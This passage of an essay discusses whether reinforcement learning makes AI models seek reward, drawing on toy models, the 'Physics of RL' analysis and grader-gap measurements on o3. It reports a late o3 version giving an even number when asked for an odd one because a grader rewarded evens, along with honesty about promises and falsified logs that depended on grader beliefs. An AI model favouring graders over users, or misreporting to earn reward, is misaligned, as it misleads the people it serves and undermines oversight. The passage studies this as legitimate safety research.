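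An agent trained on one fixed task doesn't meet the condition. In the corridor, "right, right" is the best policy whether a door on the left opens 3% of the time or 90%, so nobody could work out that probability from the agent's behaviour. Longer training on the same task wouldn't change this. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that look only one step ahead needn't contain a model of this kind.

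An agent that meets the condition may still have no goals of its own, because the theorem's goals are given to it from outside. The theorem also allows the agent to be a lookup table, since the door's probability could be worked out from a huge table of the best move for every goal in every state. But such a table grows with every new goal, while a model of the environment doesn't, so limited capacity favors a network that learns the model.

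### More steps or more environments

Turner's 2022 essay suggests that a broad curriculum might favor agents that think about reward. If one agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, each skill helps with only part of its training, while thinking about reward could help with all of it. But the essay adds that such training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In the comments on the 2024 essay, Turner agreed that very long training in rich environments, with rewards for outcomes, could produce broad agency and might be "a very bad idea". The two camps therefore disagree less about varied training than about convergence.

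*Physics of RL* (2026) models this idea mathematically. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and both rates can reach the same maximum. What the agent learns in one environment partly carries over to others. Training in the model continues until nothing changes any more, which separates the effect of variety in the environments from the effect of extra training steps.

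A stripped-down version shows the mechanism. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, $g(t)$ the advantage in success rate that this reasoning gives at time $t$, $N$ the number of environments, and $c$ the fraction of each update that carries over from one environment to another. For a simple policy gradient,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)\,g(t)\,\big(1 + c(N-1)\big), \qquad \theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

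Suppose that $p$ starts at 1%, that $c$ is 0.1, and that the advantage starts at 0.2 and shrinks by about 1% per time unit as ordinary habits catch up. These numbers are invented. After endless training in every case, the results are:

| Environments | Share of attempts that reason about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 40 | 13% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 100 | 99% |

In one environment, endless training hardly matters, because reward-seeking loses its advantage once ordinary habits work just as well. Training in more environments strengthens the push toward reward-seeking while that advantage lasts. If reward-seeking started at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, it would take about 500 environments instead of 45 to reach half of all attempts. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its fuller model, where plotting the number of environments needed against the starting share gives a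 roughly straight line on logarithmic axes.

The limit also depends on how the advantage fades. If it shrank like $0.2/t$, it would add up to infinity over time, and one environment would eventually be enough. But reaching half of all attempts would take about $10^{235}$ time units, so here too the limit would be a poor guide to any feasible run.

The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. If ordinary skills carried over better, training on more environments would reduce reward-seeking. One commenter noted that the model leaves out the cost of learning an extra skill. Another noted that arithmetic also generalises widely without being reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the model's details too seriously and accepts that even an infinitely long run could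 end in a lookup table of good actions for every training environment.

In December 2026, Apollo Research published a more formal framework, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Since adding environments then means fewer steps on each, the prediction is about how training is spread across environments. It gives no reason to expect reward-seeking from more steps on one task.

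### Whom o3 sided with

The most direct measurements come from a real training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking by how a model acts on its beliefs about the *grader*, the program or model that scores its work. In one example of this behaviour, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

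A model may distrust claims in its prompt, so the researchers changed its beliefs by further training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. A second copy trained on the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_1 - \text{rate}_2$$

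where each rate is how often that copy writes comprehensions rather than loops. If the first copy does so in 70% of cases and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority matters, because otherwise a model might write comprehensions simply because it had read so much about them.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Across three features of coding style, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between them stayed small and changed less. In two tests, one about breaking a promise to a supervisor and the other about falsifying logs, the late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

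As a check, they measured a copy of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a similarly trained copy of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

Training scores can't provide this kind of evidence for premise 4, because the invented preferences weren't part of the original training. The model had to apply a general tendency to new beliefs about what graders want. But the result is only weak evidence about the fixed-data limit. Later versions had trained for more steps, and Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the number of environments separately, so the trend could come from longer training, the range of tasks, or both. The trend is also from a single run, which doesn't show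 where it would level off.

The trend may not be universal either. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models in the two studies differ in too many ways to identify why the results differ. One possible cause is the state of the model when reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, which also appears in the equation above. A strategy that is rare at the start gets few chances to earn reward, so it grows slowly however useful it is.

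*Physics of RL* outlines an experiment that could separate the effect of more training steps from the effect of more varied environments. Researchers would choose a set of environments in which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, and fine-tune a language model to reason that way some of the time. They would then train it fully on each environment alone, and afterwards on increasingly large groups of environments. If variety has the predicted effect, the model should need less initial reward-seeking for that behavior to take over as the groups grow.
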